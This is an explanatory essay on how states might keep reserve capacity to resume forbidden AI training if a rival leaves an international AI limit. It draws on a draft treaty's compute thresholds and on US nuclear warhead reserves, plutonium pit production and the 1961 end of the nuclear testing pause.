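# Hedging and reconstitution capacity against a rival's exit from AI limits

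## AI limits, a rival's exit and the capacity to resume

Under international limits on artificial intelligence (AI), hedging means observing the limits while keeping the means to resume the work they forbid. A party to such an agreement might keep chips, skilled staff and research programs in case another party leaves, much as the United States has kept spare nuclear warheads in storage. This readiness may discourage a rival from leaving, because the rival could not count on a long lead. It also lets every state that keeps a reserve resume sooner, including one tempted to leave.

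As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), so nobody has seen a state hedge against the collapse of one. The evidence comes from nuclear and naval history, simple models, and draft agreements that spell out what an AI limit would contain.

### What a limit would restrict

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. The trained weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, while producing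 a single answer takes very little computing.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. The totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24.

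For actual thresholds, the place to look is a treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would halt progress toward superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its main thresholds are these:

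| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

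In the monitored band, a developer would hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present at the site, and either could refuse permission. The ban starts slightly below the frontier of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Existing models get a lower ceiling because 50 to 100 of them had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. Those files can't be recalled, so the lower ceiling is meant to keep people from improving them much. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

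The rule on chip clusters makes the training caps enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, which is slow enough to make cheating at that scale unattractive. A data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Parties would have 120 days to find all their clusters larger than sixteen H100s and bring them into declared facilities, and would update a register of them at least every 90 days.

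Most of those chips would stay in use. Owners could keep running existing models under supervision, but would have to switch the chips off where inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden work. Such a limit restricts how the chips are used but leaves them intact, even when they are switched off, which is why the question of resuming arises.

Better training methods and AI that does AI research could both weaken such a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so their draft also restricts research into better methods. They wanted a halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that a limit would have to cover inference too, which is harder to police. That condition looks less likely to hold now. In September 2026 Leicht, who wrote *What Would Need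 to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) with Singer, a fellow researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, observed that AI developers increasingly find their models helping them build better ones faster. A cap on training alone would leave more ways to advance AI open today than when MIRI drafted it.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted anything like the MIRI draft. When leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September, President Trump indicated he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry called the appeal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering". Singer suspects that China's position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Verification would be an obstacle even if both governments were willing, because the science of checking what a rival's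 chips are doing is, in Singer's word, "nascent".

The two governments have agreed to talk. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The announcement did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

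The November round produced no limit either. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech beforehand that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), said the dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development". When the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

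Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent's reported remarks do not mention a cap on development. They also leave unclear whether the dialogue held its own November session and whether the incident channel works yet. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

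The incident channel could still matter for hedging, because a government that sees a rival's idle data center draw power again will want a fast way to ask why. Neither side has said whether this would count as an incident.

### Leaving and catching up

*Exit* is a party's open withdrawal from the limits or open refusal to keep observing them. Country B might send formal notice that it is leaving. Or it might remain a formal party but lock inspectors out of its data centers and declare that the cap no longer applies to it.

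*Breakout time* is how long a party needs, after deciding to leave, to reach a specified capability that the limits forbid. If B decides in January and has the forbidden model in November, its breakout time is ten months. This time depends heavily on which capability is specified. A hundred thousand connected H100s could pass the 10^24 line in an afternoon, but no one knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence, which is the capability Scher and colleagues have in mind when they use the term. They suggest that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more just to rebuild the infrastructure.

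*Reserve capacity*, or latent capacity, is the stock of chips, facilities, staff, software and research programs with which restricted work could resume. A hall of switched-off chips with working power and cooling is an example. Under the MIRI draft, much reserve capacity would exist without anyone planning it, because chips that serve ordinary users could also train new models. How soon they could start training depends on details such as cabling. Training needs far more data to pass between chips than inference does, so the draft would allow inspectors to require slow connections, which a state that left the agreement would first have to rewire.

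*Hedging* is the decision to keep such a stock because a rival might leave the limits. Suppose country A has more chips than its permitted work requires. Instead of selling the extra chips, it pays every year to store them in case country B leaves.

The remaining two terms describe the side that stayed in. *Response delay* is the time from the rival's start to the other side's decision to respond, including both detection and deliberation. If A's intelligence service notices B's restart after one month and A's cabinet deliberates for another, the response delay is two months. An open exit is easy to detect once B announces it, but B may have begun earlier.

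*Reconstitution time* is how long A then needs to reach the forbidden capability itself. If that is six months, because A stored its chips and its team kept its skills, A reaches the capability eight months after B starts, two months before B does. If A had sold the chips and let the team scatter, it might need twenty months, and B would have the capability to itself for a year. These figures are invented because no state has ever left an AI limit, so there are no real ones to use.

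### Hedging, cheating and preparing to leave

A hedging state complies with the agreement, whereas a secret violator does forbidden work and hides it, for instance by training a model on 100 H100s in an undeclared warehouse. Scher and colleagues assume an efficiency at which those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. They expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Better inspection is the natural answer to secret violations, but it does much less about hedging, because the inspectors already know where the chips are and how many there are.

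Open preparation to leave is harder to tell apart from hedging, since each step may be lawful and the equipment is the same. The two differ in the direction of change. A hedge can sit untouched for years, but a government that rewires its stored chips for training, calls engineers back from other jobs and stockpiles spare parts within a few months looks as if it plans to leave by a particular date. It may, however, be reacting to something it has seen its rival do. An observer can count chips and track deliveries but has to guess why the government is acting.

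The MIRI draft avoids some of this guesswork by treating any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose. This presumption covers only violations, so it doesn't prevent a party from stockpiling chips lawfully. Because parties may withdraw, the draft would let its governing council, at first just the United States and China, cap the world's yearly production of AI chips so that no party could accumulate enough to shorten its path to superintelligence after withdrawal. Sales of chip-making machinery would need the council's consensus, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer diverts the machines or leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry under the agreement, and then withdraws.

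These provisions treat a large stock as a danger regardless of why its owner keeps it. This rule is defensible, and it applies directly to the honest hedger, whose stock is just as large.

### Two countries and a hall of idle chips

Suppose that A and B have signed a limit like the one above, and A has 100,000 surplus chips. A's officials do not want to break the agreement, but they doubt that B will keep to it forever. They know that A could respond to B's exit in six months with the chips, rather than the twenty it would need without them. So A declares the chips, switches them off and lets B's inspectors seal the doors, but keeps paying the electricians so that it can restart the chips if B leaves.

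B's inspectors report all of this accurately. B's officials then reason that if those chips would let A catch up within six months of deciding to respond, they would also let A reach the forbidden capability within about six months of deciding to leave. A's reconstitution time and breakout time depend on the same hall and engineers. A says the hall is a precaution, but it would say so even if it planned to leave, and B has no way to verify A's intent.

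B might reasonably decide to store some chips as well. A's officials, who had doubted B from the start, now learn that B is building the means to leave quickly, and they ask for a second hall. Neither side has cheated or lied. International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind.

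A could offer to scrap the hall. B would then have less to fear from a sudden exit by A. But A's reconstitution time would return to twenty months, and if B left, it would have the forbidden model to itself for a year.

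## Spare warheads and production capacity in US nuclear policy

For more than thirty years the United States has kept two kinds of reserve in case nuclear arms limits fail. It stores finished warheads, which crews could put back on missiles and bombers that carry fewer than they can hold, a step specialists call upload. It also tries to maintain what officials since 2001 have called responsive infrastructure, meaning laboratories, factories and staff able to produce or modify weapons fast enough to meet new threats. Country A's hall of sealed chips is like the first, and a chip factory that A kept in working order would be like the second. American officials spent much of this period trying to substitute one for the other, so there is a long record of how each kind of reserve has performed.

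### Thirty years of posture reviews

Recent administrations have set out their nuclear policy in documents called Nuclear Posture Reviews. In its 1994 review, the Clinton administration adopted a strategy of "lead and hedge". The United States would lead in cutting deployed weapons and encouraging arms control, but would keep a sizable inventory of undeployed warheads in case events went badly. *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd 2014), a study skeptical of the whole policy, attributes the present upload capacity to that decision.

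In its 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, the George W. Bush administration replaced the traditional nuclear "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers with a "New Triad". All three forces became a single leg, defenses became the second, and a revitalized defense infrastructure became the third. The administration planned deep cuts in warheads and wanted to be able to resume designing and making them if a rival built up its arsenal. *Responsive Infrastructure* (Scheber, 2025) recounts that the administration meant to have this posture in place within a decade.

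Barack Obama's administration dropped the New Triad in its 2010 review but kept the idea that better factories would permit a smaller reserve. In 2018, Donald Trump's first administration conceded that the responsiveness promised in 2001 was still far from being achieved, and called for much the same thing again. Joe Biden's administration removed "hedging against an uncertain future" from the official roles of nuclear weapons in 2022 but kept the reserve warheads. A year later, the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress had set up, instead listed working infrastructure as a necessary part of the hedge and advised the government to prepare some of the stored warheads for upload. In *Facilitating the Upload of Nuclear Weapons*, Trachtenberg (2025) urged Congress to make that advice on upload law.

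Through all these changes the reserve has served two purposes. It lets the military replace a type of warhead if engineers find a fault in it, and field a larger force if relations with a rival collapse. Only the second purpose concerns a rival's exit, so the American reserve is probably larger than a state would keep for that purpose alone. Its exact size is classified.

### Time, cost and visibility

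Officials have tended to describe upload as quick. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told senators in 2010 that the United States could rapidly return thousands of weapons to its strategic forces. But according to Pentagon handbook figures cited by Boyd, the readier part of the hedge needs six to 24 months to become usable, and the rest needs 24 to 60 months. The military has limited trained staff, vehicles and equipment for the work, so Boyd doubts that upload could make a difference in a crisis lasting weeks or even several months.

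New warheads take longer. In 2004 Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains American warheads, set the agency targets of fixing a fault in the stockpile within one year, adapting an existing weapon within 18 months, and designing and producing a new one within three to four years. He also wanted the country ready to resume nuclear testing within 18 months. Boyd considers these targets both optimistic and slow. In the mid-1990s, when the production complex was in better shape, engineers needed almost two years to turn one version of the B61 bomb into an earth-penetrating weapon. During the Cold War the United States had introduced a new warhead design about every nine months.

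Upload is also cheaper than building new warheads. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, called it the most timely and cost-effective way to strengthen the force. He didn't give a price, but wanted Congress to get one from the Air Force and the Navy. Building new warheads requires plants that can handle plutonium and enriched uranium. In October 2026 the NNSA put the cost of one such plant's main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

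A rival can observe a warhead factory much more easily than stored warheads. Satellites can photograph a large plant during the years it takes to build, and in the United States, Congress debates the budget and the responsible agency has to publish an environmental study. Stored warheads are kept in closed magazines. Arms treaties gave Russian inspectors access to American bases, but the inspectors could check only deployed weapons. Stored warheads are therefore a cheap and fast hedge, but a rival can learn less about them than about a factory and would have less warning before they were deployed.

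### A factory in exchange for warheads

In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration said that once the government had modernized its critical facilities, it could gradually stop keeping so many spare warheads as insurance against technical faults. Elsewhere in the review, officials applied the same reasoning to future threats. Brooks had said in 2004 that the country could reduce its stockpile much further if it could make new warheads "on a timescale in which geopolitical threats could emerge".

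*The US nuclear weapon infrastructure and a stable global nuclear weapons regime* (Immele and Wagner 2009), a paper written for the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, sorts dangers by how much warning they give. When warning is short, only finished weapons help. When it runs from several months to several years, a standing weapons factory is useful. When it is very long, as with the slow rise of a new great power, a country has time to build the factories it lacks out of its ordinary industry.

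Boyd doubts that the worst emergencies would allow that much time. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union went from partitioning Poland together to all-out war in under two years. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy publicly acknowledged the prospect of nuclear war about a week after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. If the emergency were a rival's secret buildup, the factory could respond in time only if someone discovered the buildup very early.

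Officials would also have to agree on what the rival was doing. Boyd's example is Team B, an outside panel that reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976 and reached conclusions very different from the official estimates. Waiting for certainty before restarting factories would delay a government's response, but acting on suspicion may set off a needless buildup. Still, Boyd's historical cases all unfolded quickly. The Russian and Chinese buildups that Trachtenberg describes went on for years, and a working factory could have produced warheads in that time.

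The trade also helped Obama's officials answer critics of warhead cuts, because they could point to the factories that would make up for the lost warheads. Republicans in Congress obtained a pledge to modernize those factories in exchange for ratifying New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. An AI limit might need a similar bargain to get through a legislature, in which case the size of the reserve would depend partly on what it took to win votes.

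### The record of plutonium pits

Every part of this trade depends on a working factory. Plutonium pit production has the best-documented record of any part of the complex. Pits are the cores of the fission stage that sets off a modern warhead. At the height of the Cold War, the United States made between 1,000 and 2,000 a year. In 1989, after an FBI raid, the government abruptly shut its pit plant at Rocky Flats, Colorado, for breaking regulations. At the time, about a third of the planned W88 warheads, which arm submarine missiles, were complete.

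With money scarce after the Cold War, Department of Energy officials chose to protect the laboratories and let the factories age, arguing that "the body will die without a head". Scheber considers the laboratories a success, with world-class research machines and supercomputers that attract good scientists. But the scientists have spent decades extending the life of old warheads, and nobody has taken a new design from first concept to production in that time. Some skills have therefore faded, even where staff and budgets survived.

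Moving pit production from Rocky Flats to Los Alamos was harder than expected. Technicians installed the Rocky Flats equipment in a plutonium building that was already running, but the welding machines failed to make acceptable joints, although they were doing the same job with some of the same operators. Investigators eventually traced the fault to the difference in air pressure between the two sites, which lie at different altitudes. Los Alamos got its first W88 replacement pit certified in 2006, after eleven years of work, and made 31 of them between 2007 and 2011. In 2011 staff mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph, and the building shut for several years.

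The seventeen years between the closure of Rocky Flats and a certified pit show that the owner of a closed production line may not know how long a restart would take. No one, including a rival's inspectors, could have found the welding problem by looking at an inventory of machines. The period is a poor guide to how fast the country could restart production in an emergency, because the work was not urgent and production came second to research for much of that time.

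Plans for larger output have slipped repeatedly. Federal law requires the NNSA to produce at least 80 pits a year by 2030. Since 2018 the plan has been to make 30 of them at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, in a converted plant originally meant for reactor fuel. A review that the agency itself commissioned concluded in 2019 that no available option would reach 80 by 2030. Boyd, Scheber and, for the last entry, Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, give these successive goals:

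| Date of plan | Pits per year | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 50 to 80 | About 2022 |
| 2015 | 50 to 80, at Los Alamos | 2023 |
| 2019 | 30, at Los Alamos | 2026 |
| By 2025 | 30, at Los Alamos | 2028 |
| By 2025 | 80, at both sites together | About 2035 |
| February 2026 | 60, at Los Alamos | End of 2028 |

The last goal comes from a memo by David Beck, the NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs, who also wanted Los Alamos to be able to make 100 pits a year. Beck had little choice but to rely on Los Alamos, which will be the only production site until 2035. Doubling the target while the original one was running late is very ambitious. The NNSA has also softened its deadline. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes its goal as 80 pits a year "as close to [the year] 2030 as possible".

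Los Alamos's current pit output is hard to establish. In 2024 the laboratory produced a pit for another warhead, the W87, and the pit passed inspection for use in the stockpile. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had "just begun" production, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec* (2026). In May Beck said that output would triple by the end of the year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Murray questions pit master schedule, Beck says LANL pits will triple* (2026). Since production had barely started, triple the output could still be far below 60.

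Construction at Savannah River is over budget and behind schedule. The October figure of $23.5 billion for the main building is more than double the top of the early estimates, which ranged from $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. In February the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a completion date of September 2035 and officials' warning that this date might also slip. The GAO passage, reproduced in *GAO* (2026) by the local campaign group SRS Watch, attributes the problems to difficulty hiring design engineers and a contractor that missed its targets. Across the NNSA's major construction projects, cost overruns had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since the previous assessment, and delays from nine years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026).

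Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the country does not need 80 pits a year. The pits in the stockpile are about 37 to 48 years old. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, estimated in 2006 that most of them would last at least a century, and found again in 2025 that plutonium ages slowly and poses no imminent risk to the existing weapons. JASON did recommend restoring the ability to make pits, so that the country would have options if ageing problems appear later. Immele and Wagner objected in 2009 that the hundred-year figure did not hold for some key weapons, and that the country should not stake its deterrent on never being surprised.

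According to a news story reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the program, the NNSA bases the figure of 80 on the size of the stockpile, the replacement of ageing pits, and a need for flexible and resilient manufacturing. The third reason is a hedge. If JASON is right about ageing, a rival is likely to notice that much of the planned capacity has little to do with keeping today's warheads working.

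The 2010 plan to trade stored warheads for production capacity has so far failed to meet its first condition. The factory that was to replace the warheads does not yet exist at the required size, a quarter of a century after the Bush administration gave itself ten years to build it. If the government had scrapped the warheads first and relied on that schedule, it would have had neither the warheads nor enough production capacity by the 2020s.

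### After New START

The situation the warheads were kept for arrived in stages. In 2023 Russia announced it was suspending its participation in New START, and stopped allowing inspections. The State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024, and said it could no longer confirm compliance. Yet in August 2025 the United States was still observing the limit as a matter of policy. Trachtenberg wanted it to stop at once and to let the treaty expire without extending its limits.

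During that interval, the United States had stored warheads, missiles with room for them, and a bipartisan recommendation to prepare for upload, but it had not decided to upload. The readiest warheads would have taken between six months and two years to load, so deliberation added more to the response delay than logistics did. Waiting may have been wise, since Russia had apparently stayed near the limit and a large upload could have ended that. But a short estimated reconstitution time did not produce a quick response, and a government that keeps chips in storage could hesitate in the same way.

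New START expired in February 2026, which removed the treaty's bar on upload. If the president had ordered an upload that day, and if the handbook's figures still hold, the readier warheads would have become usable between August 2026 and February 2028, and the rest between February 2028 and early 2031. In October 2026 Spaulding and Asplund still described heavier loading of land-based missiles as a dangerous step that Washington might seek to take. Without the treaty, no inspectors count the warheads on either side's missiles, so a modest upload could escape public notice.

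The visible response has been in production capacity. Beck's memo on pits is dated February 11, days after the treaty lapsed. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, it calls for a weapons complex able to supply forces "on a timeline that influences our adversaries' calculus", which restates the reasoning of 2001. In April the NNSA published a draft environmental study that examined making up to 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and 125 at Savannah River. Official policy was still 30 and 50 a year, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*.

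The trade did not account for a connection between the two hedges, spare warheads and production capacity. Uploading reserve warheads onto missiles uses up the reserve, and the United States cannot replace them until its factories work. Trachtenberg therefore wanted Congress to order new spare warheads to replace the uploaded ones, and to press the NNSA to make the pits for them.

### Reserves as a threat in themselves

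Several people inside the nuclear field have argued that such reserves endanger the stability they are supposed to protect. Immele and Wagner, writing from within the weapons establishment, wanted what they called a stable infrastructure regime, in which political shocks do not set off production races that leave one side with an advantage worth using. They thought stability was greatest when a country's arsenal and production capacity were roughly in proportion. A country with a large arsenal and little production capacity cannot recover if something goes wrong with its weapons. When arsenals are small and production capacity is large, a difference in how fast each side builds, or in when it starts, soon becomes a large difference in weapons.

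By that standard, Immele and Wagner found the capacity to make new pits acceptable but were alarmed by the capacity to reassemble weapons from stored parts. They assumed a future American stockpile of about 1,500 weapons of four to seven types. A plant making 50 pits a year could replace one faulty type in four to eight years, which they considered responsive enough, but would need 20 to 30 years to double the stockpile. The Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, had 65 bays suited to nuclear work and magazines full of parts from retired weapons. Immele and Wagner put its reassembly capacity at the top of their scale, at more than 1,000 weapons a year. That rate would double a stockpile of 1,500 in about eighteen months if the parts did not run out. They concluded that other nations must see this as by far the greater concern, and suggested cutting the capacity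 to about 100 a year.

Boyd also objects to the factories, because a more responsive weapons complex looks more threatening. Boyd sees "a certain tone-deafness" in asking rivals to accept faster warhead production as a step toward disarmament. Starting to build warheads in a period of tension could set off the security dilemma for the United States. The older idea of deterrence without assembled weapons, in which "factory would deter factory", drew this criticism for decades, and Boyd thinks advocates of responsive infrastructure gave the criticism too little thought. Boyd concedes that adding warheads to a large arsenal matters far less than going from none to some, and that the process might take years rather than weeks. An AI limit could be harder on both counts, since a party might go from no forbidden model to one, perhaps within months.

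Immele and Wagner reply that a government can design a factory so that others can see its limits. A plant sized for 50 pits a year has limited floor space and a limited number of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Visitors who walked through could satisfy themselves that it was unable to make more than about 100 pits a year, a rate at which doubling the stockpile would still take 15 years. Such a visit had a precedent in 1999, when the director of Russia's Tomsk-7 nuclear facility visited the plutonium building at Los Alamos with sensitive parts covered up. Expanding beyond about 100 pits a year would require new construction, which would be easy to see and slow to finish.

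They also found that restraint stops being useful below a certain level, because rivals will assume that a country is doing whatever their inspectors cannot rule out. The research laboratory at Los Alamos could probably make ten pits a year anyway, so a promise to make fewer than that would need almost constant monitoring and would reassure almost no one. A promise to keep no AI chips at all would have the same problem if inspectors could not reliably find a hundred of them in a warehouse.

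A smaller plant could also maintain its skills without running at capacity, by making a few pits of each type and testing old ones. The Department of Energy's *Alternatives Analyzed* (2026), a poster for public hearings on pit production, includes a similar option in which Savannah River would do the manufacturing and Los Alamos would stay on standby, making a minimal number of pits to maintain its competence.

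Transparency works much less well for the stored parts, which Immele and Wagner considered the larger problem. The United States and Russia had worked out ways to turn plutonium into reactor fuel under supervision, but only plutonium that a government had declared surplus. For parts held in reserve, inspectors would have to use tags, seals and counts at the gates of every site without learning secrets or making theft easier. Immele and Wagner thought such a system would be "very cumbersome" in the existing complex. Boyd adds that a responsive factory might need the same scrutiny as deployed weapons, which the American nuclear establishment would find "distinctly unappealing".

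Immele and Wagner accepted that even good inspection can only provide warning of breakout, not prevent it, and they wanted sanctions that governments could impose quickly when it happened. They left open whether other countries would match American restraint, a question they described as outside their competence. Their case for a moderate, visible factory therefore rests on sensible engineering and an untested guess about politics.

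The 2026 plans cast some doubt on that guess. Together the two plants in the draft study could make 205 pits a year, enough to double a stockpile of 1,500 in a little over seven years. Immele and Wagner had considered a similar expansion, to 250 a year, and found it not particularly destabilizing because it would take about ten years, including the time needed to build the extra plant. Once that plant is built, rivals no longer have the warning that its construction would give. American openness has at least let Russia and China see the numbers in advance, though those numbers show that the United States plans a much larger production capacity.

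## Two historical exits: nuclear testing in 1961 and naval limits in 1936

The United States has not yet shown how fast it could load its spare warheads if a rival left a treaty. Governments did have to resume suspended work quickly in two earlier cases. In August 1961 the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that it and the United States had kept for almost three years. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaties limiting the world's largest navies. Each time, the other side had kept only part of what it needed to resume.

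### Thirty-four months without nuclear tests

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under heavy political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year while the two countries and Britain negotiated a ban. The talks produced no treaty, and the pause rested on public statements that grew weaker with time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, pledged that his country would not test unless a Western nation did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

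The most detailed account of what followed is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle, a physicist, ran tests for the Los Alamos laboratory and was the senior scientist on the military task force for Pacific tests. He drew on internal papers and interviews with more than 70 participants, but died before finishing the book, and four colleagues completed it. They were convinced that the United States could not safely give up testing, so the book is more reliable for its dates than for the lessons it draws.

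| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 1958 | Last American test before the pause |
| November 3, 1958 | Last Soviet test before the pause |
| August 7, 1959 | The United States starts running down its Pacific test site |
| June 30, 1961 | The United States disbands its task force for Pacific tests |
| August 30, 1961 | Moscow announces that it will resume |
| September 1, 1961 | First Soviet test |
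| September 5, 1961 | President Kennedy orders underground tests |
| September 15, 1961 | First American underground test |
| April 25, 1962 | First American test in the atmosphere |

The American response delay was four days from the first Soviet explosion, and the reconstitution time was another ten. These short times overstate American readiness, because the first American test was a small underground shot with few instruments. General Austin Betts, who ran the weapons division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they learned. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union fired 45 shots in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT, and one was the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States could not test bombs that large in Nevada, where the danger of fallout kept yields low, and it needed almost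 eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere.

### What the United States had kept

The Nevada site was fairly well prepared to resume testing in 1961, mostly by luck. Engineers were using it to develop a nuclear rocket and a nuclear ramjet. Seismologists were preparing underground explosions to learn how to detect foreign tests, and the Livermore laboratory was working on a plan to dig harbors and canals with nuclear explosives. This work kept contractors, weather forecasters and radiation safety crews employed and paid for tunnels. By Ogle's count, the site had eight or ten places that could take a full-scale test when the pause ended. The laboratories had also found other work for most of their experienced testers.

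The bottlenecks were ordinary things such as holes and cable. In May 1961 the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, reported five devices on hand. His staff could have tested one about every two weeks if they had had somewhere to put them. Los Alamos wanted deep vertical holes, which would take eight to twelve weeks to prepare, but most of the construction money had gone into tunnels. The special cable that carries measurements out in the instant before an explosion destroys the instruments would take one to three months to buy. In the first week of September, the Los Alamos man at the site urgently needed 10,000 feet of it because a blade had cut a line that morning.

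Officials had known about the holes and the cable since spring, but hesitated to act because the United States was still negotiating with Moscow in Geneva. Betts warned that if the preparations became public, the United States might appear to be negotiating in bad faith. The AEC therefore charged some of the work to the seismic program, but Betts could see no way to drill without attracting attention. In July, reporters toured the site and wrote about two tunnel complexes built for nuclear tests. John Foster, who ran Livermore, argued that there was now little left to hide. Betts replied that his orders were still to do nothing the press could notice. At the end of August, nobody had permission to drill vertical holes, and the cable purchase was still only planned.

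The Pacific site had no rocket work to keep it active. In August 1959, less than a year into the pause, the authorities put Eniwetok atoll on standby, with orders to be able to resume within twelve months. The task force there shrank from 1,000 people to about 20 by December, though the AEC's test budget for that fiscal year still set aside $8 million or $9 million for minimum maintenance. When Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests, the task force used Christmas Island, which was under British rule, and Johnston Island. Part of the reserve was in a place the government no longer wanted to use, because the State Department had warned as early as 1958 that further tests in the Marshall Islands, where Eniwetok lies, would be most impolitic.

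The new Pacific operation took 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. Ogle, its scientific director, told Time that his team was "cutting corners right and left", though not on safety, and that such a series normally took two years to set up. The 24 bomb drops from aircraft near Christmas Island went well, but four of the seven armed Thor missiles launched from Johnston Island for high-altitude tests failed. One broke up a minute after liftoff and dropped debris on the island, and another burned on its pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium. Repairs and repeated tests extended the series into November. The four nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

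American readiness did not keep the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests, and may have given it an excuse. In its announcement, the Soviet government accused the United States of being about to start underground tests and waiting for a pretext. It also complained about French tests and Western plans for war over Germany, so the American test tunnels in Nevada were hardly decisive. Soviet leaders wanted to test very large bombs, and they could do so for months before the United States responded in kind.

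Kennedy was angry at having negotiated with people who were secretly preparing to test. Early in 1962 he said that any future agreement would need inspection of preparations as well as of tests, as Time's *the atom decision to test* reported. He also considered keeping the United States permanently ready to test, but rejected the idea. He said that good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay alert waiting for another country to break its word. His government had studied the idea thoroughly and found it "impossible of execution".

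### Readiness as the price of consent

In the summer of 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and lead the United States to lower its guard. They made their support depend on four commitments, known as the safeguards, which Kennedy promised to carry out. The government would run an aggressive underground test program, keep modern laboratories that could attract and hold scientists, maintain the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to monitor Soviet and Chinese activity.

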